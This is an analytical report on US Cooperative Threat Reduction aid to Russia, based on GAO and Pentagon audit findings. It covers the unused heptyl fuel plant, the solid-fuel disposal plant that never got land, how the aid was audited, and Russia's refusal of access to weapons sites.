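By July 2002 the United States had spent $95.5 million on the conversion plants, $85.4 million of it on the heptyl plant and the rest on an oxidiser plant still being designed. It had spent another $41.7 million on moving and storing the fuel, which had helped to supply the space programme. Guarding and maintaining the idle heptyl plant cost more than $197,000 a month. Officials thought they might recover about $3 million by selling its best components.

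In December 1992 Russian officials told the Pentagon that they planned to use some of the missile fuel for space launches, though they expected to need only 3,000 tonnes. According to GAO's 2005 report, Defense Department officials instead recalled being told that the space programme could not use heptyl at all. Either way, the Pentagon could have made a rough check. The auditors reconstructed Russia's consumption from launch lists on a public website and found 102 launches between 1995 and June 2002, which burned about 12,500 tonnes. If Russia had also test-fired every engine for as long as a real flight, as its officials said, the total could exceed 25,000 tonnes. In the late 1990s launches alone used 1,400 to 1,800 tonnes a year, so they would have used up the predicted 3,000 tonnes in about two years once missile fuel was the main supply. Yet the Pentagon's annual project plans never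 listed other uses of the fuel as a risk.

### What the agreements left out

The first omission was a requirement that Russia deliver the fuel. The 1993 agreement described what the Pentagon might provide and required little more from Russia than technical specifications. When the plan changed from incinerators to plants, the two sides recorded the change in a letter and a joint statement, neither of which required Russia to deliver any fuel.

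The Pentagon had also signed with the wrong part of the Russian government. The Ministry of Defence owned the fuel, but the Pentagon's partner was first the Committee for Defense Industries, then the Ministry of Economics and finally the space agency, none of which controlled it. The agency's own project manager told the auditors that the Pentagon should have had an agreement requiring the Ministry of Defence to deliver the fuel.

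The Americans' right to examine their aid covered the containers but not the fuel, which belonged to Russia and was stored in Russian tanks. They had no right to measure the fuel, and Pentagon policy officials said they had never asked for that right.

The United States then lost even the limited access it had. A US team inspected the containers in 1996, 1998 and 1999, comparing serial numbers with a list and noting each container's condition. It lacked the equipment and training to test the contents safely, so it relied on Russian officials to say what was inside, and it had no right to see the railway records that might have shown fuel going to launch sites. The inspections stopped after June 1999 because the amended umbrella agreement called for new procedures and the two sides had not agreed on any. GAO attributed the gap to Russia, which had refused audit teams entry to such sites since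 1999, and the Defense Department regarded this as a breach. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General found that the Pentagon's policy office had not arranged to discuss the matter until July 2002, and both accounts may well be right.

Finally, the agreements contained no remedy for Russia's failure to use the plant, so the Americans had nothing to invoke when they found out.

In June 2001, eight months before the telephone call, GAO concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably account for at least 95 per cent of CTR aid. That may have been right, since the plant was where it should have been and nobody had stolen it. But an audit of this kind could not reveal that the aid had lost its purpose, and GAO itself recommended that future audits assess whether projects were effective.

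It is harder to say whether Russia deceived the United States. The space agency wrote that circumstances were changing so fast that it could not properly inform the Americans without harming its plans for eliminating missiles. Its project manager said he had learned of the diversion only in late December 2001, and put 75 per cent of the blame on the Ministry of Defence, which had kept asking when the plant would be ready. The auditors did not contact the ministry and could not examine internal Russian records. Poor coordination would explain most of this, but so would the ministry wanting to keep a free plant in reserve while it sold the fuel. The Americans were also very late with the plant, which Russia had expected to be working by the end of 1997, although an agency official said the delay had little influence on the decision.

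The original purpose was to keep full storage tanks from delaying the destruction of missiles. By 2002 the tanks were almost empty, and Russia had solved the problem more cheaply than the United States had, so the outcome was not a disaster for disarmament. But the United States lost the money, which CTR could have spent on destroying something else.

### The plant that never got its land

The second project failed for a different reason. Some Russian missiles use solid fuel, which workers cannot drain. In April 1997 the Pentagon gave a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract to design, build and test a plant at Perm that would burn the fuel in a closed chamber and clean up the by-products. The plant was to dispose of 17,494 tonnes by December 2002.

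The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003) documents warnings that came before the contract. In January 1997 the Pentagon's own technical panel called local environmental permits a major risk and said the problem was political and might be very hard to overcome. On 14 April a senior official in the Russian Ministry of Defence wrote that the people and authorities of Perm would block the plant, and that Moscow would probably be unable to change their minds.

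Perm rejected it in December 1997. The Russian prime minister moved the project to Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, where residents also protested. A feasibility study was ready in May 1999, and Russian agencies took two years to approve it. Udmurt officials said that more than 80 per cent of the population opposed the plant. In July 2002 the Russian space agency promised the land by the end of September. In January 2003 the agency told the Pentagon that the land would not be available and recommended ending the project.

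The Pentagon had spent $99.7 million by April 2003. It spent only $17.5 million of this on the work up to the feasibility study, then $55 million while Russian officials considered the study, and $27.2 million after they had approved it but before anyone had the land. The auditors calculated that a phased contract, with a decision before each phase, would have saved the last two sums, or $82.2 million. The agreement with Russia did not mention the plant or make anyone responsible for obtaining land and permits. The Pentagon first listed the land as a risk in its project plans in April 2002.

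There is no sign that the Russian government wanted this plant to fail. It had promised something it could not deliver without the regional government's consent, which Russian rules required. A remedy clause aimed at Moscow might have changed little. Testing early whether the region would agree would have been far more useful.

### How the Pentagon responded

From July 2002, American and Russian officials met twice a year to review projects that rested on unwritten assurances. They began to sign joint plans that set out each side's duties and each project's assumptions and milestones. In August 2002 they amended the missile agreement to let the Pentagon audit income from CTR aid. The Pentagon also drafted an arrangement for continuous access to project sites while contractors worked there.

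The Pentagon also changed its contracts, which now usually had three phases, with conditions for moving from one to the next. In 2003 it stopped a Ukrainian missile project in the development phase because it thought Ukraine's preferred method of destruction was too risky. Under the joint plans, either side could halt work if the other failed in its duties. From March to June 2004 the Americans suspended new construction at a chemical weapons plant until Russia dropped its demand for unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

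The Pentagon gave up on a new plant for disposing of solid rocket fuel and offered to pay Russia a fixed fee for each rocket motor it burned at existing sites. Russia would obtain the permits and land and commit to destroying one type of missile by the end of 2008 and another by the end of 2016. The Pentagon kept some of the risk because it still expected to pay an estimated $44.9 million for some storage and for improvements to the sites.

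The auditors had also recommended remedies for cases in which Russia failed to use the aid. The Deputy Under Secretary of Defense formally agreed, but added that remedies "may not be beneficial from a policy perspective" and promised only to investigate. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General asked for a clearer answer.

The official's doubts have some merit, though the published summary gives no reasons for them. No court could easily force Russia to pay. Withdrawing other aid would also have hurt the United States by leaving more missiles in place, and a demand for repayment might have given Russian officials another reason to conceal a change of plan. But these objections to harsh remedies apply only weakly to a right to stop spending, which the Pentagon in effect adopted through its phased contracts and joint plans.

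GAO judged in 2005 that the new controls had reduced the risks but had not eliminated them. A recipient could still change its goals, withhold a permit or refuse entry.

### Clauses that would have helped

The wording below is illustrative and comes from no signed agreement. It assumes a project like the heptyl plant, with the figures left blank.

1. **Delivery.** "The recipient will deliver at least __ tonnes of fuel to the plant every three months, starting when the plant opens. The ministry that owns the fuel is a party to this agreement."
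2. **Measuring the stock.** "Before construction begins, and twice a year afterwards, the payer's staff may measure the fuel in the named depots, sample the containers and copy their transport records."
3. **Continuity.** "If the parties amend this agreement, the existing inspection procedures remain in force until they agree new ones."
4. **Change of plan.** "If the recipient intends to use more than __ tonnes for another purpose, it will tell the payer within 30 days. The payer may suspend new spending while the parties review the project. Prompt notice carries no penalty."
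5. **Land and permits.** "The recipient will obtain the site and all permits by __. Until the payer has copies, it will pay only for studies."
6. **Remedy.** "If the recipient uses the fuel elsewhere without notice, it will put the value of that fuel towards another project on the agreed list."
7. **Late delivery by the payer.** "If the plant opens more than a year late, the recipient may use the fuel that it could not store, and its delivery duty falls by the same amount."

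The second clause would probably have helped most. If the ministry had accepted it, falling stocks would have alerted the Americans within a few years. If the ministry had refused, the Americans would have learned before spending $95.5 million that the owner of the fuel was not committed to the project. The fifth clause would have stopped most of the spending at Votkinsk. The first and sixth would have been hard to enforce, but to get a signature, the Pentagon would have had to ask the ministry directly what it planned to do with the fuel.

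The fourth and seventh clauses protect the recipient. Russia had a fair complaint about a plant that was more than four years late, and officials are more likely to report a sensible change of plan if they are not penalized for reporting it.

### Whether aid frees money for new weapons

Good clauses can keep a crane at the right site, but they cannot control how the recipient spends the money it saves by not buying cranes. Representative Gerald Solomon told Congress during the debate on the 1997 budget that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". He complained that the United States was paying to dismantle old missiles while Russia built new ones. His colleague Duncan Hunter asked whether the subsidy made sense, and Donald Rumsfeld expressed a similar concern in January 2001, during his confirmation as Secretary of Defense.

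The size of the problem depends on two shares:

money freed for weapons = aid × share that replaces the recipient's own spending × share of the savings that goes to weapons

Suppose the aid is $400 million a year, close to what Congress often provided. If Russia would have paid for a quarter of the work itself, the aid frees $100 million. If Russia then spends 40 per cent of that on weapons, the harm is $40 million a year in extra weapons spending. Both percentages are invented, and no outsider could observe the real ones, because they depend on what Russia would have done without the aid.

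The Congressional Research Service sets out the case made by CTR's defenders. They first replied that Russia received technology, expertise and services, not cash it could divert. This addresses fears of theft but is a weak reply to Solomon, because giving Russia a crane it would have bought anyway still saves it the price of the crane. Their second reply answers Solomon directly. They argued that without the aid, Russia would have kept modernising and left its old weapons in place. If so, the aid replaced no Russian spending and therefore freed no money.

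Some evidence counts against this second answer. Russia had already eliminated many of the weapons covered by START before much American help arrived. The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have complied with the treaty on its own, but argued that the aid made the reductions faster and safer. That is a reasonable defence, but it implies that Russia would have paid for some of the work eventually. Russia also had money for a new long-range missile, the SS-27, and reportedly for a huge underground military complex in the Urals.

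However, the recipients fell behind schedule in the mid-1990s, which suggests that they were short of money for dismantling or unwilling to spend it. The SS-27 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It carries a single warhead, and American negotiators had tried to steer Russia towards such missiles and away from large ones with many warheads, which they considered better suited to a surprise attack. CTR had also spent only about $120 million across all the recipients in its first three years, far too little to account for much modernisation.

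The objection was probably right about some of the missile work and wrong about the scale of the harm. It applies most strongly where the recipient already has the duty and the means to do the job, and least where the recipient would never have paid for the job itself. A payer can therefore limit the harm by funding work the recipient would never have paid for, or by requiring the recipient to keep up its own spending on the funded work, although the payer would then need to see some of the recipient's budget.

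Some of CTR's critics similarly complained that US grants to weapons scientists were supporting Russian weapons programmes, because GAO had reported in 1995 that some of the scientists might still be working for weapons institutes. The State Department replied that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' income so that they would not sell their skills abroad, not to replace their other jobs. By that standard, a grant succeeded if the scientist turned down an offer from another country, even if he or she stayed at a Russian weapons institute.

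The rocket fuel was a more direct subsidy than any of these, because American money had helped drain and transport a product that Russia then used commercially. About 15,000 tonnes of heptyl remained in missiles that Russia planned to dismantle. The Pentagon accepted that it should monitor the income from this fuel and that the money should go to other CTR projects, but the auditors were still asking how it would ensure this when they finished their report.

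## Auditing the aid

The Pentagon formally checked the cranes, railcars and containers it supplied through visits called audits and examinations. The Americans had the right to make these visits from June 1992, but they did not audit any equipment in Russia for almost three years. They planned the first audit for July 1994, but when they gave notice, Russian officials raised questions about the procedures, and the two sides did not meet to resolve them until March 1995. GAO reported that year that the Americans had assured the Russians that an audit differed from arms control verification. The Russians had some reason to wonder about this, since most audit teams came from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which also inspected Russian bases under the arms control treaties.

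### From selection to report

Pentagon officials first chose a project to audit. They weighed the value of the equipment, the risk that someone would lose, misuse or divert it, the date of the last audit and how accessible the site was. They had no formula for combining these factors, and GAO found in 2001 that they could not always explain why they had scheduled a particular audit. They presumably favoured accessible sites, which would have drawn auditors towards the places where the host had least to hide. The team leader then proposed the sites and items to examine, on the advice of project managers and contractors.

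The Pentagon then notified the host. The chemical weapons agreement that Ledogar circulated in 1992 required 30 days' notice and allowed three examinations per calendar year. By 2001 the same limits applied to every project. The host also had to approve the visit and issue visas. A month is long enough for a host to repair a crane it has neglected, or to borrow one to hide that the original is missing.

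The team also needed to know what to look for. The Pentagon wrote a plan for examining armoured blankets, which protect warheads in transit, during the audit it had hoped to make in 1994. Auditors were to look for worn spots, folds and rips as signs of use. But the agreements required Russia to use the aid only for its intended purpose, and GAO pointed out that a worn blanket cannot show that. The Pentagon wrote no such plans for the audits it made in the first half of 1995. Officials briefed the teams orally and told GAO that they were not trying to establish whether the aid was used only as intended.

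The team took an inventory on site. The first equipment audit in Russia, in May 1995, covered 115 kits for making railcars safer for carrying nuclear weapons. The auditors saw eight converted railcars and 32 uninstalled kits, counted a sample of the parts, and read documents accounting for all 115 kits. If each railcar took one kit, they saw 40 kits and relied on documents for the other 75. A smaller audit could be more thorough. In early 2001, a team examined about $270,000 worth of office equipment at a business centre in Reutov. They checked every high-value item, met the people who used the equipment and reviewed their training records.

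Finally, the team wrote a trip report, which the Pentagon used in its annual account to Congress. The accounts left out some of the detail in these reports. Those for 1997 and 1998 listed each item where the Pentagon had delivered it, even if someone had since moved it. The Pentagon told Congress that it had accounted for about two-thirds of the equipment by value during 1997, but officials could not tell GAO in its 2000 review where that figure came from. The figure for 1998 was 54 per cent, and it included supplies and small items that the auditors had not checked.

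An inventory team would also not notice the loss of equipment that was never on its list. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Annual Report* (2003) notes that the Pentagon had no complete records of the equipment it had delivered before fiscal year 1999.

### Auditing without going in

Russia would not let Americans into its warhead storage sites, so the two governments negotiated a separate agreement for auditing the equipment there by photograph. A US team met Russian officials, gave them American cameras and film, explained how to photograph each item, and supplied a unique identifier that had to appear in every picture. The Russians took the photographs and brought them back to the team, which compared them with the American and Russian inventory lists. GAO staff watched one of these audits in January 2001. A photograph from that month shows a large container for transporting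 warheads, with the American identifier taped to its side.

This was an ingenious way to check on the equipment while revealing less about the sites. The identifier kept the Russians from handing over old pictures, and the Americans learned nothing about the layout or guarding of the site. The Pentagon accepted the photographs as proof that the equipment was at the storage sites. But a photograph of a label taped to a container shows only that the two were together after the Russians received the label, not where they were. Russia could have driven the container to another yard and photographed it there. The method depended on the fact that Russia had little reason to do so.

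The Pentagon found other ways to check the aid without entering the sites. Russia moved some of its warhead railcars to another location so that Americans could look at them. In Ukraine, the Pentagon gave the Ministry of Defence $10.3 million to help remove the last warheads and eliminate some of the missiles. It made this rare cash grant because Ukraine's agreement with Russia barred foreigners from watching the work. GAO reported in 1997 that Pentagon auditors had checked the ministry's financial statements for $1.75 million of the grant.

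Auditing accounts also has limits. European Union auditors examined the Moscow centre that paid weapons scientists and found its financial statements fair. But they had only restricted access to the records of the institutes where the scientists worked, so they could not tell whether the institutes had claimed the same costs from somebody else.

### What GAO found in 2001

Congress asked GAO to assess whether this checking worked. Between October 2000 and May 2001, GAO staff joined a Pentagon team on two audits in Russia, one at Reutov and one for the photographs. The GAO staff also read every audit trip report from 1999 and 2000 and interviewed five of the eight audit team leaders and four of the six main programme managers, but they did not do their own count.

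The Pentagon completed 14 of the 23 audits it had planned for 2000. It cancelled or postponed the other nine, mainly because of the dispute with Russia over procedures. GAO had earlier counted 17 completed audits out of 20 planned for 1998, and 22 out of 24 for 1999.

Even so, GAO considered at least 95 per cent of the aid accounted for, and the rest was mostly equipment at sites that Americans had no right to enter or did not visit. GAO called this "reasonable but not absolute assurance".

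The percentages are easy to misread because they refer to the value of all the aid, including services. Five per cent of the $2.5 billion total is $125 million, while all the equipment was worth $340 million. GAO's finding is therefore compatible with more than a third of the equipment, by value, having gone unseen. The unseen items were also the most sensitive, as they included the equipment for storing and moving nuclear warheads.

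In its account for 1996, the Pentagon admitted three cases of misuse and described the corrective measures it had taken. The cases involved computers for export control in Kazakhstan and, in Russia, emergency response equipment and a crane. GAO does not record whether auditors, managers or someone else discovered the problems.

### Why the managers knew more than the auditors

From 1999, Russia refused audit teams access to sites where it eliminated missiles, bombers and submarines with American equipment, and to sites connected with storing weapons-usable nuclear material. It usually still admitted American project managers to the same sites. The Pentagon tried to negotiate a new arrangement, mostly with Minatom.

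The most likely explanation is that a site that turned the manager away delayed its own money, while an audit brought the host no benefit and some risk of embarrassment. Managers' visits also had a separate legal basis, at least under the chemical weapons agreement, so a dispute over audit procedures would not necessarily have affected them.

Managers also visited much more often than auditors. GAO counted 70 visits by managers between October 2000 and February 2001. They inspected equipment on 30 of these visits, and inspected and accepted finished work on 13. In fiscal year 2002, GAO had 133 managers' trip reports and 14 audits to review.

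Contractors saw still more. At a training centre in Sergiev Posad, an American contractor kept staff on site and reported every week. Another company maintained all the equipment the programme had supplied, and scheduled 361 visits between May 2000 and April 2001. The hosts refused nine of them, all at Russian sites for eliminating strategic weapons. A mechanic who regularly services a crane will notice if it disappears and can probably tell from the wear whether anyone is using it, without the host having to think of the visit as an inspection.

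The Pentagon also used intelligence reports from across the American agencies, which analysts at a centre for weapons intelligence assessed in a secret annex to the annual account. In 1996 satellites and other remote sensors detected no diversion of aid. The details are classified and GAO did not comment on them, so it is hard to know how much weight this deserves. Satellites might well detect a missing railcar but would be little help in tracking office computers.

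Programme officials told GAO that the cancelled audits in Russia did not matter, because managers' visits and intelligence had already given them enough information. GAO largely agreed, finding that audits often repeated checks managers had made and added little.

This judgement needs some qualification because the officials were vouching for their own projects, and managers, unlike outside auditors, want their projects to continue. Before the 2001 fiscal year, managers did not routinely write down what they saw, and their frequent visits did not prevent the Pentagon's rocket fuel loss.

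Pentagon officials conceded that the audits added little but wanted to keep them, partly to preserve the right to audit. That seems wise, because the right continued after the work was finished, when managers no longer had a reason to visit. A payer that stops using such a right may find it hard to revive.

GAO recommended checking effectiveness and aiming audits at the projects that other methods covered least. The Pentagon responded with a risk score based on ten criteria and agreed to assess effectiveness from time to time. GAO found in June 2005 that the Pentagon, which had completed 77 projects by then, still had no procedure for reviewing projects when they ended.

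### Choosing which trucks to see

One of GAO's examples of duplication came from a site in Ukraine where the programme was helping to eliminate strategic weapons. In October 2000 a project manager saw 16 of the 33 dump trucks that the United States had supplied, and in December an audit team saw 17. Both relied on records for the rest. The two visits would have covered all 33 trucks if the auditors had taken the manager's list and asked for the ones he had not seen. GAO does not say whether the auditors did this.

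How much can inspectors learn from seeing about half the trucks? Suppose, purely for illustration, that three of the 33 trucks on the list do not exist. The inspectors choose 17 entries at random and ask to see those trucks. They miss the problem only if all three false entries are among the 16 they did not choose. There are C(33,3) = 5,456 ways of picking three entries from 33, and C(16,3) = 560 ways of picking three from the unchosen 16. So

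probability of finding a gap = 1 − C(16,3)/C(33,3) = 1 − 560/5,456 = 0.897

or about 90 per cent. For a list of N items of which m are missing, inspectors who choose n at random find at least one gap with probability 1 − C(N − n, m)/C(N, m).

The chance of detection rises from 52 per cent with one false entry to 98 per cent with five. Random checks are therefore good at exposing large-scale theft but can easily miss a single lost truck. Inspectors can also check a smaller share of a longer list. If 30 trucks were missing from a list of 330, they would need to see only 23 for the same 90 per cent chance.

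All of this depends on who chooses which trucks to inspect. If the host chooses, it will show real ones, and the probability of finding a gap can be zero. Seeing more trucks barely helps, because the host could present 30 of the 33 trucks on the list without revealing that the other three do not exist.

A host can also defeat a random choice less openly. It might say that the three trucks are away on a job, and if the inspectors accept this, the chance of detection is zero again. With 30 days' notice, it might borrow three similar trucks. Inspectors can guard against these tricks by choosing which trucks to see after they arrive, checking serial numbers against the delivery records, and insisting on seeing any absent truck later. Papers written by the host for the unseen trucks add little protection.

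The 90 per cent figure does not apply to the real audits, because team leaders chose what to examine by judgement. Inspectors who know where the risks are can do better by judgement than by chance, but nobody can calculate how likely they are to succeed. In 2000 the Pentagon told GAO that it could be confident of the condition of all its aid by verifying a sample. GAO replied that it had not evaluated the sampling.

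### What a clean audit proves

A clean audit proves that the items the team saw were at the site on the day of the visit and appeared to work. If the team chose those items at random, it can also estimate how likely it is that a given number of the others are missing. The audit cannot show what the host did with the equipment before or after the visit.

An audit reveals even less about the recipient's weapons. The photograph of the warhead container showed that Russia still had the container, but not how many warheads it had carried or whether they were being sent for dismantling or back into service.

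The plutonium store at Mayak presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Pentagon finished it in December 2003 at a cost of about $335 million. American engineers could confirm that the building met the design, but GAO reported in 2005 that more than ten years of discussion had produced no agreement allowing Americans to monitor what Russia put inside. In its 2003 report, GAO had criticised the Pentagon for not telling Congress that Russia planned to store weapon-grade plutonium there. Plutonium can be weapon-grade without ever having been in a weapon, so a full store would not prove that Russia had dismantled any weapons.

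Congress seems to have hoped that accounting for the aid would reveal more about Russia's arsenal. In 1999 it ordered the Pentagon to include specific information on Russian tactical nuclear warheads in the annual account of the aid. The Pentagon sent this information in a separate report in January 2001. The auditors could not have supplied it, because their audit rights did not cover warheads.

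## When the recipient refuses entry

When Russia turned an audit team away, the Pentagon could usually rely on what its project managers had already seen. It could not do so in projects to protect nuclear warheads and material from theft, because a refusal there could stop the aid itself.

Better protection required more American access to the site. The Defense and Energy departments both worked in two stages. At a warhead site, the first stage cost about $1 million, mostly for fences, guard towers and vehicle barriers, which help to keep strangers out. It required little study of the site. The second stage cost about $10 million and added systems to detect intruders and control which staff could enter, so it also guarded against theft by insiders. This stage depended on an assessment of the site's own weaknesses, and neither department would start it without a visit.

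### Where the Americans got in

In a GAO report of March 2003, Christoff recorded how far this work had gone in different parts of the Russian state. The weapons complex in the first row is a network of ten closed cities where Russia makes, refurbishes and dismantles nuclear weapons. The 12th Main Directorate is the branch of the Russian Ministry of Defence that looks after warheads.

| Places | Who ran them | Progress by early 2003 | American access |
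|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons complex | Minatom | Work finished at 14 of 133 buildings | None at 98 buildings (74 per cent) |
| Civilian and naval fuel sites | Minatom, research institutes and the navy | Work finished at 85 of 110 buildings | Generally good |
| Navy warhead sites | The navy | First stage installed at 33 of 36 sites, both stages at 8 | Visits to 24 of the 33 |
| Other warhead storage sites | 12th Main Directorate | About a third of the American fencing installed | Two demonstration sites |
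| Biological sites with joint research | Nine organisations | Equipment installed at 2 of 49 sites, planning at 2 more | Many sites closed |
| Chemical weapons stores | Munitions Agency | Work on schedule at the 2 sites chosen, out of 7 | Good |

The first row covers every building in the weapons complex that GAO thought relevant, but the navy's row covers only sites where the navy had asked for help, which makes a high success rate much easier to achieve. The Energy Department also disputed the building counts, saying that they included alarm stations and other buildings that held no nuclear material. It counted 87 relevant buildings in the weapons complex and said that it had no access to 47, or 54 per cent. Its own figures still show the contrast, with work finished at 13 per cent of the buildings in the complex and 64 per cent of the civilian and naval fuel buildings.

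The biological figure is low partly for reasons unrelated to access. The Pentagon started this work only in 1998, because it gave biological security a lower priority. It signed no new contracts from January to August 2002, after the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements. Some of the 49 sites may also not have held dangerous germs, and a Pentagon official expected to help about 20 eventually.

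### Why some sites opened and others stayed closed

Russia said it restricted access to protect its national security, and Minatom cited the laws on state secrets. These reasons explain well enough why access differed between the weapons complex and the civilian fuel plants. Officials in the complex told GAO they would probably never let Americans into the most sensitive areas.

Secrecy explains the warhead case less well. Of the 33 navy sites that received help, 24 were operational, such as piers where submarines carrying nuclear missiles docked. The Americans visited most of the navy's sites, but the 12th Main Directorate kept them out of depots where some of the warheads were only waiting to be dismantled. Pentagon officials suggested that Russian law might treat storage sites as more sensitive than operational ones. That may be so, but if the main evidence that a site is sensitive is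 that Russia closed it, sensitivity does little to explain the closure.

In July 2002, GAO staff toured two navy warhead sites, but Minatom would not let them into a civilian fuel plant at Novosibirsk where the Energy Department had already paid for a new storage facility. A warhead site is presumably more secret than a fuel plant, so the ministry in charge must have made some difference.

The navy and the 12th Main Directorate shared control of five storage sites, which allows a closer comparison. The navy asked the Energy Department for help with these sites, and the directorate asked the Pentagon. By early 2003 the Energy Department had installed the first stage at all five and the second at one, while the Pentagon had not begun the second stage at any storage site in Russia. The secrets at the five sites were the same whichever Russian body asked for help. But the two requests went to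 different American departments, and some officials thought the navy was more relaxed because the Energy Department sent civilians. GAO also does not say how many of the five sites Energy Department staff had entered.

Some officials may have refused aid at the biological sites because they feared what accepting it would imply. After ratifying the treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme that employed 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, but Russia never disclosed all the sites. The Ministry of Health kept American aid out of its five anti-plague institutes and their field stations. According to Pentagon officials, the ministry worried that joining a threat reduction programme would amount to admitting that the institutes had worked on weapons. Two larger centres that had certainly worked on them, Vector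 in Siberia and Obolensk near Moscow, accepted fences and sensors, perhaps because their past was already harder to deny.

The same explanation is harder to test at four Ministry of Defence laboratories that also stayed closed, because a laboratory would refuse visitors whether it was hiding past work or present work. In testimony the same month, Christoff reported American concern that offensive research might be continuing at the ministry's sites. One of the four, Kirov-200, began to open after Senator Lugar helped start talks with its managers in August 2002. Russia was by then transferring it to the Ministry of Education, which American officials expected to allow security work. The transfer may have led to the opening, or Russia may have transferred the laboratory because it no longer held any secrets.

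Chemical weapons were different because Russia had already declared them. In 1998 it reported a stockpile of 40,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visited the stores regularly. Pentagon officials believed this was why their own access was so good. A host that already receives foreign inspectors reveals little more by admitting a few others. The same was true of the missiles Russia scrapped under START.

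Still, this evidence comes from only two sites, Kizner and Shchuch'ye, which the Pentagon chose because their shells were small enough for a thief to carry. The agency that ran them also had much to gain from good relations. The United States was helping to build a plant to destroy the weapons, and the Pentagon expected to contribute $890 million to it. The agency's head cared more about that plant than about the $20 million for security.

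The chemical stores had an international declaration, a cooperative agency and the prospect of much more money, while the Defence Ministry's laboratories had none of the three. There are too few groups of sites to tell how much each factor contributed, and most of the explanations are American officials' guesses about Russian motives. Still, the five shared sites and the Novosibirsk refusal suggest that the choice of partner matters even when the secrets are the same. The two American departments acted on this idea by letting whichever had better access do the work when their plans overlapped. The Energy Department defended the arrangement when GAO criticised it as poor coordination.

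### A general agreement on access

The Energy Department's broadest attempt to overcome the refusals was an agreement it signed with Minatom in September 2001. In April 2002 the department said the agreement would let it start work at several closed buildings, but by January 2003 it had not gained access to any of the sites where it was waiting to begin.

The agreement specified which American staff could visit, how often and for how long, but did not oblige Minatom to open any additional building. Minatom also used the agreement to keep people out. In 2002, it refused GAO staff entry at Novosibirsk and Mayak because their names were not on the access list. Four years later, Minatom's successor, Rosatom, barred another GAO team from every site Rosatom controlled because the team's members were not among the 185 people on the list. Rosatom told them only after they had arrived in Russia.

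The Energy Department had a reasonable defence. Early in 2001 Minatom had warned that Russian security authorities would end all visits, to civilian and military sites, unless the two sides signed such an agreement. Russia had already cancelled some trips. The department thought the agreement preserved its existing access, though it had hoped for more. Both accounts can be true. A payer that wants new sites opened should probably name them in the agreement, and one that wants independent auditors to see the work should reserve places for them on the list.

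### Substitutes for a visit

When Russia would not admit a full team, the Americans sometimes settled for less. Christoff lists photographs and videotape taken before and after the work, an inspection by a single member of the American team, and a written certificate from the site's director.

The certificate requires the least from the host but is also the weakest evidence, since the director has an interest in the money. Photographs are better, but the host chooses what to photograph, as in the Pentagon's photographic audits. Even a single visitor can try an alarm or ask why a door is open. The weaknesses of certificates and photographs are tolerable for security work, because Russia also wanted to prevent the theft of its plutonium and had little reason to fake an alarm system. Poor workmanship and neglect were more likely problems than deception, and a photograph taken on the day of installation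 cannot show later neglect.

At Snezhinsk, a weapons laboratory in the Urals, the Energy Department used video and photographs to assess part of a building it could not enter. The department had access to the rest of the building, which must have made the pictures easier to interpret. By January 2003 it had not used the method anywhere else in the complex.

Another way around the problem was to pay for a new storage building and move the material into it, because Americans could inspect the empty building without seeing anything secret. At Novosibirsk, one new building replaced nine dilapidated ones, and the Energy Department was planning others for the weapons complex, including one at Snezhinsk. Once the host has filled the building, the payer again needs permission to look inside, as the long talks over the Mayak plutonium store showed.

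### Withholding the money

The Pentagon and the Energy Department both wanted to see finished work before they paid for it. The Pentagon's position was partly due to US procurement rules, which left its officials little room to bargain. The Energy Department had earlier been less strict and had spent about $1 million on a building at Snezhinsk that its staff had never entered. An official told GAO that the department would not have approved this spending under its later policy.

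The rule kept the Pentagon from paying for work it could not check, but it also left warheads less well guarded. The Pentagon had bought 123 kilometres of fencing for the 12th Main Directorate's storage sites and begun delivering it in late 1997. The Ministry of Defence agreed to install it at its own expense. By spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had put up 42 kilometres, without revealing where, and was more than two years behind schedule. Installation cost about $1 million a kilometre, so the remaining 81 kilometres would have cost roughly $81 million. The ministry said it did not have the money, and the Pentagon would not pay because it could not visit the sites.

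Paying without a visit may have been sensible. Suppose, with invented values, that a kilometre of working fence is worth $3 million to the payer and costs $1 million to install. Paying without a visit is then worthwhile if the chance of proper installation is better than one in three. Russia had an interest in guarding its own warheads, so the chance may well have been higher than that. But paying once without an inspection weakens the payer's case for inspecting next time, and contractors who expect no inspection have less reason to do the job well. The Pentagon might have tried paying for one site's fence in return for dated photographs before deciding about the rest. GAO does not mention any such trial.

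Withholding money may have worked in one case. In 1999 the Energy Department suspended work at a civilian site because it could not get in. Talks resumed in 2001, Russia then allowed several visits, and the department expected to start work early in 2003. GAO does not explain why Russia changed its position, so the suspension may be only part of the reason.

A harsher option was to cut unrelated aid until Russia opened the warhead sites. Harold Smith, who had overseen the Nunn–Lugar programme at the Pentagon under President Clinton, rejected this in an article for the Arms Control Association. He thought the United States gained too much from the other projects for the threat to be credible.

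### Spending it elsewhere

When the Energy Department could not enter buildings, it mostly spent money on other work instead. From 1993 to 2000, protecting buildings made up 72 per cent of its spending on nuclear material security. In 2001 and 2002, when Congress gave it more money, that share fell to 43 per cent. The rest went to work such as making transport safer, equipping guards, and running the systems it had already installed.

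Christoff accepted that these efforts were useful but objected that they did not directly help secure every building. The Energy Department replied that its experts considered material most vulnerable while it was being moved, and that an alarm is of little use if the guards respond slowly. The department had the better argument on transport, at least, because its staff could check the trucks and railcars outside the closed cities and so reduce a serious risk without entering the secret sites.

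The danger is that money goes to the sites that grant access rather than the ones that pose the most risk. The Pentagon's next two biological projects were at Golitsino and Pokrov, which worried it less than some of the closed sites. The warhead programme had its great success at navy sites, where the Energy Department worked at the Russian navy's invitation. But in January 2003 new American guidelines ruled out further help at most of the operational navy sites, because it might strengthen Russia's nuclear forces.

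### Whether Washington asked for too much

Smith blamed both governments for the deadlock over warhead storage, the Americans for "requesting too much" and the Russians for granting too little. The United States wanted to improve more than 50 sites. Smith thought it should ask to enter only a handful and pay Russia to move all its spare warheads to those. Fewer sites would be cheaper to guard and would expose less to foreigners.

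This would have been a better request if Russia had wanted to consolidate its warheads, but Smith admitted that Russia had shown no sign of wanting to. Russian military planners wanted tactical weapons near the borders, and Russia could not afford to build the new stores. In the meantime, thieves could still have attacked the old sites.

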